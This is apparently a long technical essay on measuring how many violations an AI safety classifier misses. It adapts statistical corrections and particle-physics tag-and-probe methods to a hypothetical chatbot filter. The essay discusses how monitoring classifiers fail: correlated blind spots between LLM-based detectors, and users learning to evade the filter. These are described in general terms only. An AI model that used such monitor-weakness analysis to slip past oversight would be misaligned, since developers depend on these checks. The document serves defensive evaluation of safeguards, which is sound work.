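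*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias is usually upward. The practice was common enough in microbiology that Hadgu (2000) campaigned against it in an editorial, *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. The remedy is to send the experts a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to calculate sensitivity, specificity and their intervals from this design without assuming that the two methods err independently. The remedy is valid but slow for the invented service, because the experts would have to read an average of about 167,000 conversations that both methods labeled harmless to find one of the 60 hidden violations.

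### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct the totals instead of the individual labels. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. Let θ be the true share of violations in a group of conversations, s the share of violations that reviewers recognise, and c the share of harmless conversations that they clear. The share they report, p, combines correct reports and false alarms:

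p = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1).

To estimate recall, the developer applies this correction separately to flagged and unflagged conversations. Reviewers report 10,185 of the 9,995,000 unflagged conversations, so p is 0.001019. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 0.001 and dividing by 0.949 gives 0.00002, which corresponds to the correct count of 200 misses.

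In practice the developer has to estimate s and c from items with trusted labels, and at this prevalence it must know c almost exactly. If the developer believes that reviewers clear 99.91% of harmless conversations instead of 99.90%, the formula gives about 1,250 misses and a recall of 39%. If it believes 99.89%, the formula gives a negative number of misses. To estimate the number of misses to within 100, the developer would need trusted labels for about 38 million harmless conversations, nearly four times its total traffic. Confirming the positives takes far less work. The correction works better on the flagged conversations, where 16% are violations and a false alarm rate of 0.1% has little effect.

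The correction can work well when both outcomes are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to estimate its error rates. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time for each of six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The researchers also found that estimating the win rate from human votes alone would have been better than using any of the seven judges they compared on this benchmark, although using GPT-4.1-mini did help on another benchmark.

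The formula also assumes that reviewers' error rates are the same wherever the developer applies them. The rates are easy to measure on flagged conversations, which contain many violations, but those are violations that a classifier can recognise. Suppose reviewers never raise false alarms, and recognise 95% of the violations the classifier flagged but only 50% of those it missed. If it flagged 800 violations and missed 200, its true recall is 80%, but reviewers find 760 and 100, which gives 88%. Dividing both counts by 0.95 doesn't change that estimate.

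### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Latent-class models try to estimate the reviewers' error rates with no trusted labels at all. They treat the truth as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. In the classic version, which Hui and Walter published in 1980, two tests examine everyone in two populations with different prevalence. If the tests err independently once the truth is known, the share of population k that both call positive is

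θₖ × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − θₖ) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂),

and the other combinations of verdicts have similar formulas. Each population supplies three independent proportions, so there are six equations. There are also six unknowns, namely s and c for each test and θ for each population, and the model can solve for all of them. The two tests could be the filter and a reviewer, and the two populations could be two countries. The error rates must be the same in both.

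The weak point is again the assumption that the filter and the reviewer make errors independently. Violations that both miss look exactly like harmless conversations, so the model will count many of them as harmless. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that independence is implausible for a panel of language models, because they share training data and alignment methods, and shows that without it the verdicts no longer determine a single answer. Some latent-class models allow for dependence, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and produce very different sensitivities, so it recommends reporting results from several.

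*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a latent-class model to repeated verdicts from one judge. The model requires only that the judge accept good items more often than bad ones, which means its two error rates must add up to less than 1. The smallest judge in the study barely met this condition, with error rates that added up to 0.908. It accepted 78.6% of the items it should have rejected, so majority voting over repeated runs would only have made it more consistently wrong about those items.

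The developer can at least test for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends checking whether judges' verdicts remain correlated after accounting for the probable true label, and using a small set of trusted labels to choose between models. At the invented service, this set would need to include misses, which the developer has trouble finding.

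### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no assumption about how the model errs. A model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the developer uses the differences in that sample to correct the model's total. With 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless conversation, the estimate for N unflagged conversations is

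misses ≈ (sum of model labels over all N) + (N ÷ n) × (sum of human label − model label over the n that people reviewed).

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is bad, as long as the human labels are correct and the sample is random or weighted by inclusion probability.

The corrected estimate may still be imprecise. Suppose a model with the error rates above labels all the unflagged conversations, 10,185 of them as violations, and people review a random 10,000 of the same conversations. They would expect to find about ten of the model's false alarms, and each one reduces the estimate by about 1,000. By chance they could easily find four or 16, so the estimated number of misses could range from about 6,000 to minus 6,000.

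A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight on the model's labels when they are noisy. By the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the best weight here is

θ × (1 − θ) × (s + c − 1) ÷ (p × (1 − p)),

or about 0.02. PPI++ would practically ignore the model, and the developer would save about 2% of the human labels it would otherwise need.

Human review is more useful if people check all 10,185 of the model's positives, which leaves 190 real misses, and then a random sample of what the model cleared. If that sample contains no violations, estimated recall is 800 ÷ 990, or 81%. The sample is necessary because reviewing only the positives would be discrepant analysis again. Only the sample could show that the model had overlooked half of the misses instead of 5%, and finding them there would take as many reviews as finding rare violations in any other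 random sample.

The two corrections also fail under different conditions. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the share of correct answers differed between the human-labelled data and the data being evaluated, but the judge's error rates stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference became biased, while Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. A developer that reused last year's human labels after prevalence had changed would face the same problem. Fiedler examined the opposite case, in which the error rates differ.

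His example used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions. One model, Gemma 3, was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5. A judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which s + c − 1 was only 0.09. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its 95% interval excluded the true difference. Flagged and unflagged conversations may well differ as much as two models' answers do, so a developer should measure reviewer errors separately in each group.

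### When the standard itself is unclear

All these corrections assume that each conversation has a true label. Suppose the invented service's policy doesn't settle whether another 500 conversations are violations, and the filter flags 100 of them. Recall is 80% under a narrow reading that excludes them and 900 ÷ 1,500, or 60%, under a broad reading that includes them. If reviewers judged the flagged conversations by the narrow reading in January and the unflagged ones by the broad reading in March, estimated recall would be 800 ÷ 1,400, or 57%, which is wrong under either reading. The developer should judge both groups by the same frozen version of the policy. It can also report recall twice, once counting the doubtful cases as violations and once not. The FDA suggests calculating results both ways in a similar manner for medical tests that return equivocal results.

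*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) gives an example of how much the standard can matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers often write security rules. Yan examined how many of these rules match a built-in control that would block the action outright instead of relying on the model to obey. A search for words such as "must" and "never" in 481 public files produced 4,661 passages. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and 144 of those as having a matching control.

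Two security practitioners then labelled 180 passages, 60 from each of three groups, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They settled their disagreements afterwards.

| The model's classification | Passages | Labelled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 60 | 63.18 |
| Security rule without a matching control | 726 | 60 | 12.10 |
| Security rule with a matching control | 144 | 60 | 2.40 |

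Against these labels, the model's recall for security rules was 67.2%, with a 95% interval from 52.3% to 86.7%, and its precision was 89.4%. The published figures imply that the practitioners found six security rules among the 60 passages that the model had classified as unrelated to security. Each of the six counts as 63 passages in the recall estimate, so changing one of those labels would move recall by three or four points. The practitioners initially disagreed about whether 18 of the 180 passages were security rules, and the second practitioner was almost always the one who said they were. How they settled a few borderline cases could therefore have affected recall noticeably.

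The word search was a separate stage and also missed rules. When one practitioner read 50 complete files, the search had found 63 of their 95 security rules, or 66.3%. Multiplying the search's recall by the model's suggests that together they found about 45% of the rules in the files.

The share of security rules with a matching control changed even more with the standard. It was 16.6% by the model's labels and 14.3% by the labels of one practitioner using a loose standard. Under the strict standard the two practitioners finally applied, it was 4.4%, with an interval from 2.6% to 6.7%. The two standards differ on rules such as "run npm publish only when cutting a release". Claude Code can block the command, which publishes a software package, but it can't tell whether a release is under way. Only the loose standard counts that as a match.

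The practitioners' agreement rates did little to reveal this. They agreed on whether something was a security rule in 90.0% of passages, with a kappa of 0.77 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed on whether a rule had a matching control in 111 of 115 cases (96.5%), with a kappa of 0.89. Yan takes this as evidence that other people could reproduce the labels with the same written guide, not that the guide's definitions are correct.

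## Tag-and-probe checks

When violations are rare, random samples contain few misses, and reviewers' false alarms can outnumber the real misses. Particle physicists handle a similar scarcity with the tag-and-probe method. They measure a trigger's efficiency only on particles identified in a way that didn't depend on whether the trigger fired. An AI developer could likewise collect violations found independently of its filter and count how many the filter had flagged.

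This takes far fewer reviews because the second route leads reviewers to conversations that are much more likely to be violations. But the result is right only if the filter catches the violations found this way at the same rate as all the others.

### Two muons from one particle

The standard example is the Z boson, a heavy, short-lived particle that sometimes decays into two muons. Physicists want to know what share of muons fire the trigger, but the experiment saves an event only if at least one muon did. The method, which *Commissioning and early physics analysis with the ATLAS and CMS experiments* (2010) sets out for this decay, works as follows:

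1. In a saved event, find a well-identified muon that fired the trigger. This is the tag, and it explains why the experiment kept the event.
2. Find a second muon candidate, the probe, using loose criteria that don't involve the trigger. (It has nothing to do with the small classifiers that are also called probes.)
3. Calculate the mass of the particle that the two could have come from. If it matches the mass of the Z boson, the probe is very likely a real muon.
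4. Check whether the trigger also fired on the probe.
5. After many such events, estimate how many of the probes were background, meaning that they didn't come from a Z boson, and subtract them.
6. Divide the number of probes that fired the trigger by the number of all probes.

The tag had already ensured that the event would be saved, so the probe was free to pass or fail.

Suppose the trigger fires on 80% of muons, and 1,000 Z bosons each decay into a pair of muons. Both muons fire the trigger in 640 events, one does in 320, and neither does in 40, so the experiment loses those 40. Of the 1,920 muons in the saved events, 1,600 fired the trigger, so a simple count would give 83%. Tag-and-probe instead uses each of those 1,600 muons as a tag and checks whether its partner also fired the trigger. The partner did in 1,280 cases, or 80%. The 40 lost events don't affect this result because neither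 muon in them could have been a tag.

Background can distort this result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 probes are background, and that the trigger fired on 10 of them and on 720 of the 900 real muons. The raw efficiency is 73%, and subtracting the background gives 80%. In *Muon reconstruction performance of the ATLAS detector in proton–proton collision data* (2016), only about 0.1% of the selected pairs were background. Physicists estimated part of this background from pairs in which both muons had the same electric charge. A Z boson produces muons of opposite charge, but some kinds of background produce same-charge and opposite-charge pairs about equally often.

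*Performance of CMS muon reconstruction in pp collision events* (2012) describes another technique a developer could borrow. The researchers required each probe to leave a muon-like signal in the calorimeters, which measure energy, and this reduced the background by about a factor of three. The requirement used no information from the muon system, so it didn't favour muons that the muon system could already recognise.

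The trigger may also respond to one muon because of the other if they fly close together. *Performance of the ATLAS muon triggers in Run 2* (2020) therefore excludes pairs below a minimum separation, as the CMS study does. Even when the muons are far apart, requiring the pair to have the right mass links the direction and energy of one to those of the other. *Measurement of the charge asymmetry in top quark pair production* (2012) warns that this can bias the measured efficiency, and that the method leaves out events in which only one muon was found. Physicists can test for such effects in simulated collisions, where they know the true efficiency. In ATLAS simulations, tag-and-probe agreed with the true efficiency to within statistical uncertainty, according to *Muon reconstruction efficiency and momentum resolution of the ATLAS experiment* (2014).

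### Reference triggers

The tag can also be something quite different from what the trigger looks for. In Husemann and Schröder (2019), in *ENHEP Tutorial*, students measure a trigger that should fire on jets (sprays of particles) with a momentum across the beam of more than 500 GeV. They use events that a second trigger, the reference trigger, saved because of an isolated muon. Then

efficiency ≈ (events in which both triggers fired) ÷ (events in which the reference trigger fired).

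The tutorial covers other possible reference triggers. A trigger that fires at random would be independent of the jets, but it would save very few events with such energetic jets. A trigger that accepts any muon, isolated or not, is less safe, because muons are often produced inside jets. Another jet trigger with a lower threshold, such as 300 GeV, works only for jets that it almost never misses. Otherwise, a jet whose momentum the detector badly underestimates can fail both triggers and drop out of the calculation.

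A developer would make this mistake if it tested its filter on violations that the same filter finds at a lower threshold. The earlier figure of 89% for the invented service was too high for this reason, since it was based only on the flagged conversations and the 5,000 just below the threshold.

### LHCb's TISTOS method

LHCb, a Large Hadron Collider detector that specialises in particles containing heavy quarks, uses a version of the method in which different parts of one event act as tag and probe. *TriggerCalib* (Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues, 2025) describes this version for a case where the signal is the decay of a particle called the B⁺ meson. The b quarks that form such particles are usually produced in pairs, so the same collision often contains a second heavy particle that can also fire the trigger.

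Physicists sort the saved events into overlapping categories. An event is "triggered on signal" (TOS) if the B⁺ decay would have fired the trigger by itself. It is "triggered independently of signal" (TIS) if something else in the event would have been enough. An event in both categories is TISTOS. Software assigns the categories by comparing the detector hits each candidate left. If another candidate that fired the trigger shares fewer than 1% of its hits with the B⁺ decay, the event counts as TIS.

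The efficiency of the whole trigger is the number of triggered events, N(trig), divided by the number of all B⁺ decays, which nobody knows. But the share of decays that are TIS can be estimated among TOS events, as N(TISTOS) ÷ N(TOS). If that share is the same among all decays, then

efficiency ≈ [N(trig) ÷ N(TIS)] × [N(TISTOS) ÷ N(TOS)].

Suppose there are 1,000 decays, of which 800 are TOS, 175 are TIS and 140 are both. The trigger saved 800 + 175 − 140, or 835 events. The formula gives (835 ÷ 175) × (140 ÷ 800), or 83.5%, which matches the 835 saved out of 1,000. A filter's recall corresponds to the efficiency of the signal part alone, N(TISTOS) ÷ N(TIS), which is 140 ÷ 175, or 80%.

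The two categories are not quite independent, though these numbers were calculated as if they were. If one particle of a pair has high momentum, the other tends to as well, and the trigger selects for high momentum. In simulated data, Albrecht and colleagues found that B⁺ mesons in TIS events had more momentum across the beam than B⁺ mesons in general, so an efficiency measured on TIS events would be too high.

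The remedy is to divide the data into bins of similar momentum and to estimate the number of decays in each bin, i, separately:

efficiency ≈ N(trig) ÷ [sum over bins of N(TIS, i) × N(TOS, i) ÷ N(TISTOS, i)].

Within a narrow bin, all the mesons have about the same momentum, so momentum can no longer link the two categories. Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier LHCb work in which the estimate for simulated data approached the true efficiency as the number of bins increased. But narrow bins contain few events, so the estimate is less certain. Physicists therefore repeat the calculation with other bins and tag triggers, and treat any change in the result as part of the uncertainty.

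The method fails when the selection being tested also determined which events are available. LHCb Starterkit's *Evaluating trigger efficiencies with TISTOS and TriggerCalib* explains that physicists can't apply it to the last selection stage their data went through, because every event they have is TOS for that stage. N(TISTOS) then equals N(TIS), so the signal part appears to be 100% efficient. A safety filter tested on its own review queue gets a recall of 100% for the same reason.

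### Possible tags for a safety filter

Tag-and-probe doesn't appear to be an established method among AI developers, at least under that name, so applying it to safety classifiers is a proposal. A tag would be any sign of a violation that doesn't depend on the filter. The developer would send every tagged conversation to reference review, keep the confirmed violations, and calculate

recall ≈ (tagged violations that the filter flagged) ÷ (all tagged violations).

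Reference review replaces background subtraction. Suppose the invented service collects 2,000 tagged conversations, and 175 of them are violations. Finding that many violations by random sampling would take about 1,750,000 reviews. Reviewer errors also matter less. A false alarm rate of 0.1%, which ruined the estimate for all traffic, would produce about two false alarms among the 1,825 harmless conversations.

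User reports are the most obvious tags. People are more likely to report blatant violations, which the filter is also more likely to flag, so recall would appear too high. The same happens if the developer trained the filter on earlier reports. Blocking can make recall appear too low, because a user may have nothing to report if the filter blocks the response. If users reported only violations that the filter let through, the check would give a recall of 0%. Manickavasagam adds that many harms are under-reported, partly because some users don't report content they were looking for. On a chatbot, the person who asked for help with a weapon is often the only one who sees the answer.

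Outside referrals, such as those from the police, another company or a security researcher, don't rely on users to report themselves. There will probably be few of them, though, and some will depend on the filter. A researcher may report a prompt because it got past the filter, which makes recall appear too low. Recall will appear too high if police inquiries are included that began with an account the developer flagged and passed on, as some may have.

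A second detector could supply many more tags, as long as it relies on different signals, such as payment details, the timing of requests or behaviour across many conversations. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization alongside its classifiers. A model summarises interactions and then summarises the summaries, so it can detect harm that emerges only over many exchanges, such as a click farm. It also looks for overtly harmful use that its instructions don't specifically describe.

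But if the filter and the second detector are both built on language models, they may share blind spots, just as model judges do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found especially strong correlations between models with the same base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither of the last two papers tested safety classifiers.

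The closest match to the pair of muons is an account that the developer has already confirmed as abusive. The conversation that exposed the account is the tag, and the account's other conversations are the probes. Suppose the invented service's 1,000 violations come from 500 accounts with two each. Half of the accounts write plainly, and the filter flags 95% of their violations. The other half use coded language, and the filter flags 65%. The filter therefore flags 800 violations, for a true recall of 80%. If each flagged violation is a tag and the same account's other violation is the probe, the filter flags about 662 of the 800 probes, and the check estimates recall at 83%. The estimate is too high because accounts that write plainly supply more of the tags, and their other violations are also easier to catch. It could instead be too low if users change their wording after the filter blocks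 them. The developer can reduce the problem by starting from accounts it found for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as payment fraud.

Each of the account's other conversations still needs its own reference review. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for summarising conversations and grouping similar ones, describes a network of accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic removed the accounts for coordinated abuse. If a developer counted all these conversations as violations, its filter would appear to have missed many violations.

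The same paper includes a comparison that partly resembles a tag-and-probe check. Anthropic took a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, and a model gave each one a concern score from 1 to 5. For each group of similar conversations, the researchers compared the average score with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the differences pointed to possible misses. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained fictional roleplay.

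That 31% isn't a recall figure, because some of those conversations may have been harmless. Anthropic also treated the model's scores as the truth, whereas in a tag-and-probe check the second route only supplies candidates for reference review. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so according to the paper, it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### How large the bias can be

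The effect of dependence between tags and flags follows from the definition of covariance. Among all violations, let F mean that the filter flagged the violation and T that a second route tagged it. The check estimates the share of tagged violations that were flagged:

estimated recall = P(F and T) ÷ P(T).

The covariance of F and T is P(F and T) − P(F) × P(T). It is positive if tagged violations are more likely than others to be flagged, and zero if tags and flags are independent. Since P(F) is the true recall,

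estimated recall = true recall + Cov(F, T) ÷ P(T).

Even a small covariance can cause a large error if tags are rare, because the formula divides the covariance by the share of violations that are tagged.

Suppose half of the invented service's violations are easy to detect and half are hard. The filter flags 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, and users report 30% and 5%, respectively. The table shows the numbers to expect on average.

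| | Violations | Flagged | Tagged | Tagged and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 475 | 150 | 142.5 |
| Hard | 500 | 325 | 25 | 16.25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 175 | 158.75 |

The check gives a recall of 158.75 ÷ 175, or 91%. The covariance is 0.15875 − 0.8 × 0.175, or 0.01875, and dividing it by 0.175 shows that the check overestimates recall by 10.7 percentage points. With 175 tagged violations, the usual 95% interval runs from about 86% to 95%, which excludes the true recall of 80%. More reports of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce this error.

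In this example, tags and flags are correlated only because both depend on a violation's difficulty, so the developer can correct the error by calculating recall separately for easy and hard violations. Recall is 142.5 ÷ 150, or 95%, for the easy ones and 16.25 ÷ 25, or 65%, for the hard ones. Weighting each group by its true share of violations, which is half, gives an overall recall of 80%.

The developer has to know those shares and can't take them from the tagged violations, 86% of which are easy. But if reviewers have read all the flagged conversations and sorted the violations by difficulty, the developer can estimate the size of each group by dividing the number of flagged violations in it by the group's recall. This gives 475 ÷ 0.95 = 500 easy violations and 325 ÷ 0.65 = 500 hard ones. LHCb's binned formula does the same calculation.

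The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the result for the hard group depends on only 25 tagged violations. Even if the developer knew the true shares exactly, the margin of error would be about ±10 points, compared with ±4 before the correction.

### The link to capture-recapture

Biologists have long used the same arithmetic to count animals. In the method known as capture-recapture, they catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the share of marked animals in the second batch should be close to the share of the whole population that was marked in the first. If n₁ is the number of animals in the first batch, n₂ the number in the second, and m the number caught both times, then

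population ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

LHCb's formula is this calculation applied in each bin, with TOS and TIS as the two catches. For a safety filter, the first catch is the flagged violations and the second is the tagged ones. In the example with easy and hard violations, the estimated total is 800 × 175 ÷ 158.75, or 882, but the true total is 1,000. Dividing 800 by 882 gives 91% again, so capture-recapture isn't an independent check on the tag-and-probe figure. Both calculations assume that tagged violations are no easier to flag than the rest, which is false in this example and makes the estimated total 118 too low.

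*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the method to two text classifiers that screened a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. One searched for keywords and flagged 49 markets, the other compared meanings and flagged 56, and 30 markets were flagged by both. With a correction for small samples, the formula gives a total of about 91 markets, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The paper uses this estimate only to diagnose how the classifiers fail, not as a population total, because the estimate is too low when classifiers tend to flag the same markets.

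Two catches give three counts: the items caught both times, only the first time and only the second. These are enough to calculate the population size and the two capture rates, but not a fourth unknown, how strongly the catches depend on each other. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, propose a model that estimates this dependence from data divided into groups. Each group adds three counts, but also adds four unknowns if everything can differ between groups. Any such model must therefore assume that the groups have something in common.

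### A ceiling instead of an estimate

Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for a related problem, estimating how many posts a platform wrongly removed by comparing the mistakes its auditors found with those users successfully appealed. An obvious mistake is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal, and the chance of discovery varies sharply between mistakes. The researchers conclude that the estimate would be too unstable to be useful. Their paper reports no results, so this conclusion is based on argument rather than measurement. The same argument applies to blatant violations, which are more likely both to be flagged by a filter and to be reported by users.

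The proposed ceiling on recall is the one given earlier, T ÷ (T + (1 − δ) × C), where T is the number of violations caught, C is the number of confirmed misses, and δ is the share of those confirmations that may be mistaken. Each genuine confirmation identifies a different miss, so there are at least (1 − δ) × C misses, and recall is highest if there are exactly that many. The ceiling holds regardless of why people report some violations and not others.

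In the example, users reported 175 violations, and the filter had missed about 16 of them. If all 16 were correctly confirmed as violations, recall is at most 800 ÷ 816, or 98%. This ceiling is correct but not very informative, because the filter's recall is 80%. The ceiling counts only the 16 reported misses, as if there were no others. Tag-and-probe also uses the 159 reported violations that the filter caught to estimate how common misses are.

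A ceiling can still disprove an exaggerated claim. If the invented service claimed a recall of 95%, 43 confirmed misses would disprove it, since 800 ÷ 843 is just under 95%. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform with 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses can't have a recall above 88%, even if every removal was correct. Each new confirmed miss lowers the ceiling, and the developer can recalculate it at any time without waiting for a representative sample. But Agarwal and colleagues stress that a high ceiling isn't evidence of a good filter. It may only mean that few people report violations.

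The ceiling also depends on several conditions:

- The reviewers who confirm a miss must use the same evidence, policy version and standard as the original decision. If a user supplies new information, the case doesn't count.
- Repeated reports of the same violation count once, because ten reports of one miss don't show that there are ten.
- T must include everything that was caught within the scope of the claim.
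- If T is uncertain, the developer must use an upper bound, not a best estimate.

The third condition is easy to break in a layered system. Suppose the developer of the invented service wants a ceiling on the combined recall of all its safeguards. Other systems catch 100 of the filter's 200 misses, so overall recall is 90%. If users report all 100 remaining misses but the developer counts only the filter's 800 catches, the calculated ceiling is 800 ÷ (800 + 100), or 89%, which is too low because it is below the true recall.

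Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the last condition with 100 correct removals and 5 confirmed misses, for a true recall of 95.2%. If an audit estimates by chance that only 95 of the removals were correct, the formula gives a ceiling of 95%, which is invalid because it is below the true recall. A developer that doesn't want to audit its catches can set T to the number of flagged items, which is always safe. But the invented service has low precision, so this raises its ceiling to 5,000 ÷ 5,016, or 99.7%.

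### How far grouping can help

Physicists expect their tags and probes to be correlated and still find the estimate useful. They measure the correlation and divide the data into subsets until it has little effect. To do the same, a developer mainly needs to know which properties link its tags and flags.

Physicists know that momentum and angle matter and can record both for each particle, but "easy" and "hard" are much vaguer categories. Suppose the hard group at the invented service is really a mixture. The filter flags 90% of one half and users report 9% of it, while the filter flags 40% of the other half and users report 1%. Across the whole group, the filter still flags 65% of violations and users report 5%. But nine in ten reported violations come from the easier half, so the check estimates the group's recall at 85% rather than 65%. Combined with 95% for the easy violations, this gives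 an overall estimate of 90%, and dividing the violations into two groups has removed almost none of the error.

The developer could look for such problems by dividing the groups further, for example by language, topic, length or severity, which itself affects recall. If the estimate keeps falling as the groups become smaller, the earlier groups were too coarse. The developer could also compare different tags within each group. If user reports give a recall of 90% and police referrals give 60%, at least one of them depends on the filter or favours violations of a particular difficulty. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the tags are sound, because both may miss the violations that are hardest to notice.

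A further test compares violations that have two tags with those that have only one. If tags favour easy violations, the filter should flag more of those with two. Suppose a second type of tag, independent of the first within each group, also finds 30% of the easy violations and 5% of the hard ones in the original example. The filter would then flag 94% of the violations with both tags and 89% of those with only the first. But the developer would have only about 46 violations with both tags, so chance could easily produce or hide a five-point difference.

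This shortage of data is a serious handicap. Albrecht and colleagues validated their software on about 700,000 simulated decays, enough to fill many bins, while the invented service has 175 tagged violations. The developer also can't simulate its traffic nearly as confidently, although it can plant test cases with known answers to check whether the calculation works. Unlike muons, users can change their behavior to avoid detection. A user who learns how to get past the filter may learn to avoid the second detector as well, so a correlation that was negligible last year may not be now.

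If the developer is confident that tagged violations are at least as easy to flag as the rest, it can treat the tag-and-probe figure as a ceiling on recall instead of an estimate. In the original example, the ceiling would be 91%, or about 95% allowing for chance. That is more informative than the 98% ceiling from confirmed misses alone, but it relies on an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues don't need. The assumption could be false if users can't report blocked responses, or if researchers submit prompts because they got past the classifier.

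Neither approach can measure recall for violations that no second route finds. If nobody reports a certain kind of request and no other detector recognises it, that group has no tagged violations, and LHCb's formula becomes zero divided by zero. The developer would have to include such conversations in its random or weighted samples to learn about them.

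## Efficiency curves and changes in traffic

The invented filter's recall of 80% is an average. In the tag-and-probe example, it caught 95% of the easy violations and 65% of the hard ones. An efficiency curve breaks recall down further by plotting it against a property of the violations, such as their severity or the length of the conversation. The curve also helps the developer judge how long an estimate stays usable, since recall can change when the violations change, even if the filter stays the same.

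### Rise, midpoint and plateau

Physicists usually plot a trigger's efficiency against a quantity that slower software calculates later from the full data. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* calls this plot a turn-on curve. Efficiency is close to zero at low values, climbs through a turn-on region and levels off at a plateau. The midpoint is the value at which efficiency reaches half its plateau level.

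*Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) contains such curves for tau leptons, heavier relatives of the electron and the muon. One trigger fires if a tau's momentum across the beam appears to be above 25 GeV. The researchers found taus with a tag-and-probe method and calculated their momentum with the slower software. They included taus down to 20 GeV so that the plot would also show the rise in efficiency. The lower-momentum taus came from Z bosons and the higher-momentum ones from top quarks. Efficiency on the plateau was between 90% and 98%.

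### Why a sharp threshold produces a gradual rise

A trigger fires whenever its fast measurement is above the threshold, so its efficiency jumps from 0 to 100% there when plotted against that measurement. Efficiency rises gradually when plotted against the slower, better measurement because the fast one contains errors. The trigger accepts some particles below the threshold by overestimating them and misses some above it by underestimating them.

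The same would happen with a filter whose score was a rough measure of severity. Suppose reviewers rate severity, y, from 0 to 10, and the filter's score is y plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the filter flags scores of at least θ, then

recall at severity y = P(y + error ≥ θ) = Φ((y − θ) ÷ σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a threshold of 6, recall would be as follows.

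| Severity | Recall if σ = 1 | Recall if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 16% |
| 5 | 16% | 31% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 84% | 69% |
| 8 | 98% | 84% |

*Calorimeter-Based Triggers* gives the same S-shaped curve for triggers, and adds that it deviates from this shape if the size of the errors varies with the quantity being measured.

A systematic error moves the curve sideways. If the filter scored everything one point too low, the midpoint would be at 7 instead of 6. ATLAS found that the efficiency of its jet triggers rises steeply close to the nominal thresholds, and *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* takes this as a sign that the fast and slow energy measurements use compatible scales.

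A safety classifier's score usually estimates how likely an item is to be a violation, not how severe it is, so its curve may be much flatter than this or have dips. Published curves of this kind for safety classifiers are hard to find, and the examples here are invented.

An efficiency curve shows a filter's recall for each group of violations at a fixed threshold. It is easy to confuse with two more common plots, the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. Both of these plots vary the threshold and average over all violations. On a ROC curve, the invented filter at its actual threshold is a single point, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.042%. The efficiency curve shows how that recall differs between groups of violations. It leaves out harmless conversations, so a filter that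 flagged everything would have a flat curve at 100%. The developer should therefore publish the flag rate with the curve.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

Severity is an obvious variable to use for a safety classifier. The developer could also use the conversation's length, its language, or the number of turns before the harm appears. Languages have no natural order, so the result is a bar chart rather than a curve, but the developer calculates it in the same way. Suppose reviewers at the invented service sort the 1,000 violations into three grades of severity.

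| Severity | Violations | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Medium | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Severe | 300 | 285 | 95% |

The developer has to measure the property without using the filter's verdict. If the developer took severity from the filter's own score, the curve would be a step from 0 to 100% for any filter. Reviewers who can see the verdict cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose they upgrade 40 of the flagged medium cases to severe and downgrade 40 of the missed medium cases to mild. Recall then appears to be 57% for mild cases, 88% for medium and 96% for severe. Overall recall is still 80%, but the filter looks much better on medium cases than it is.

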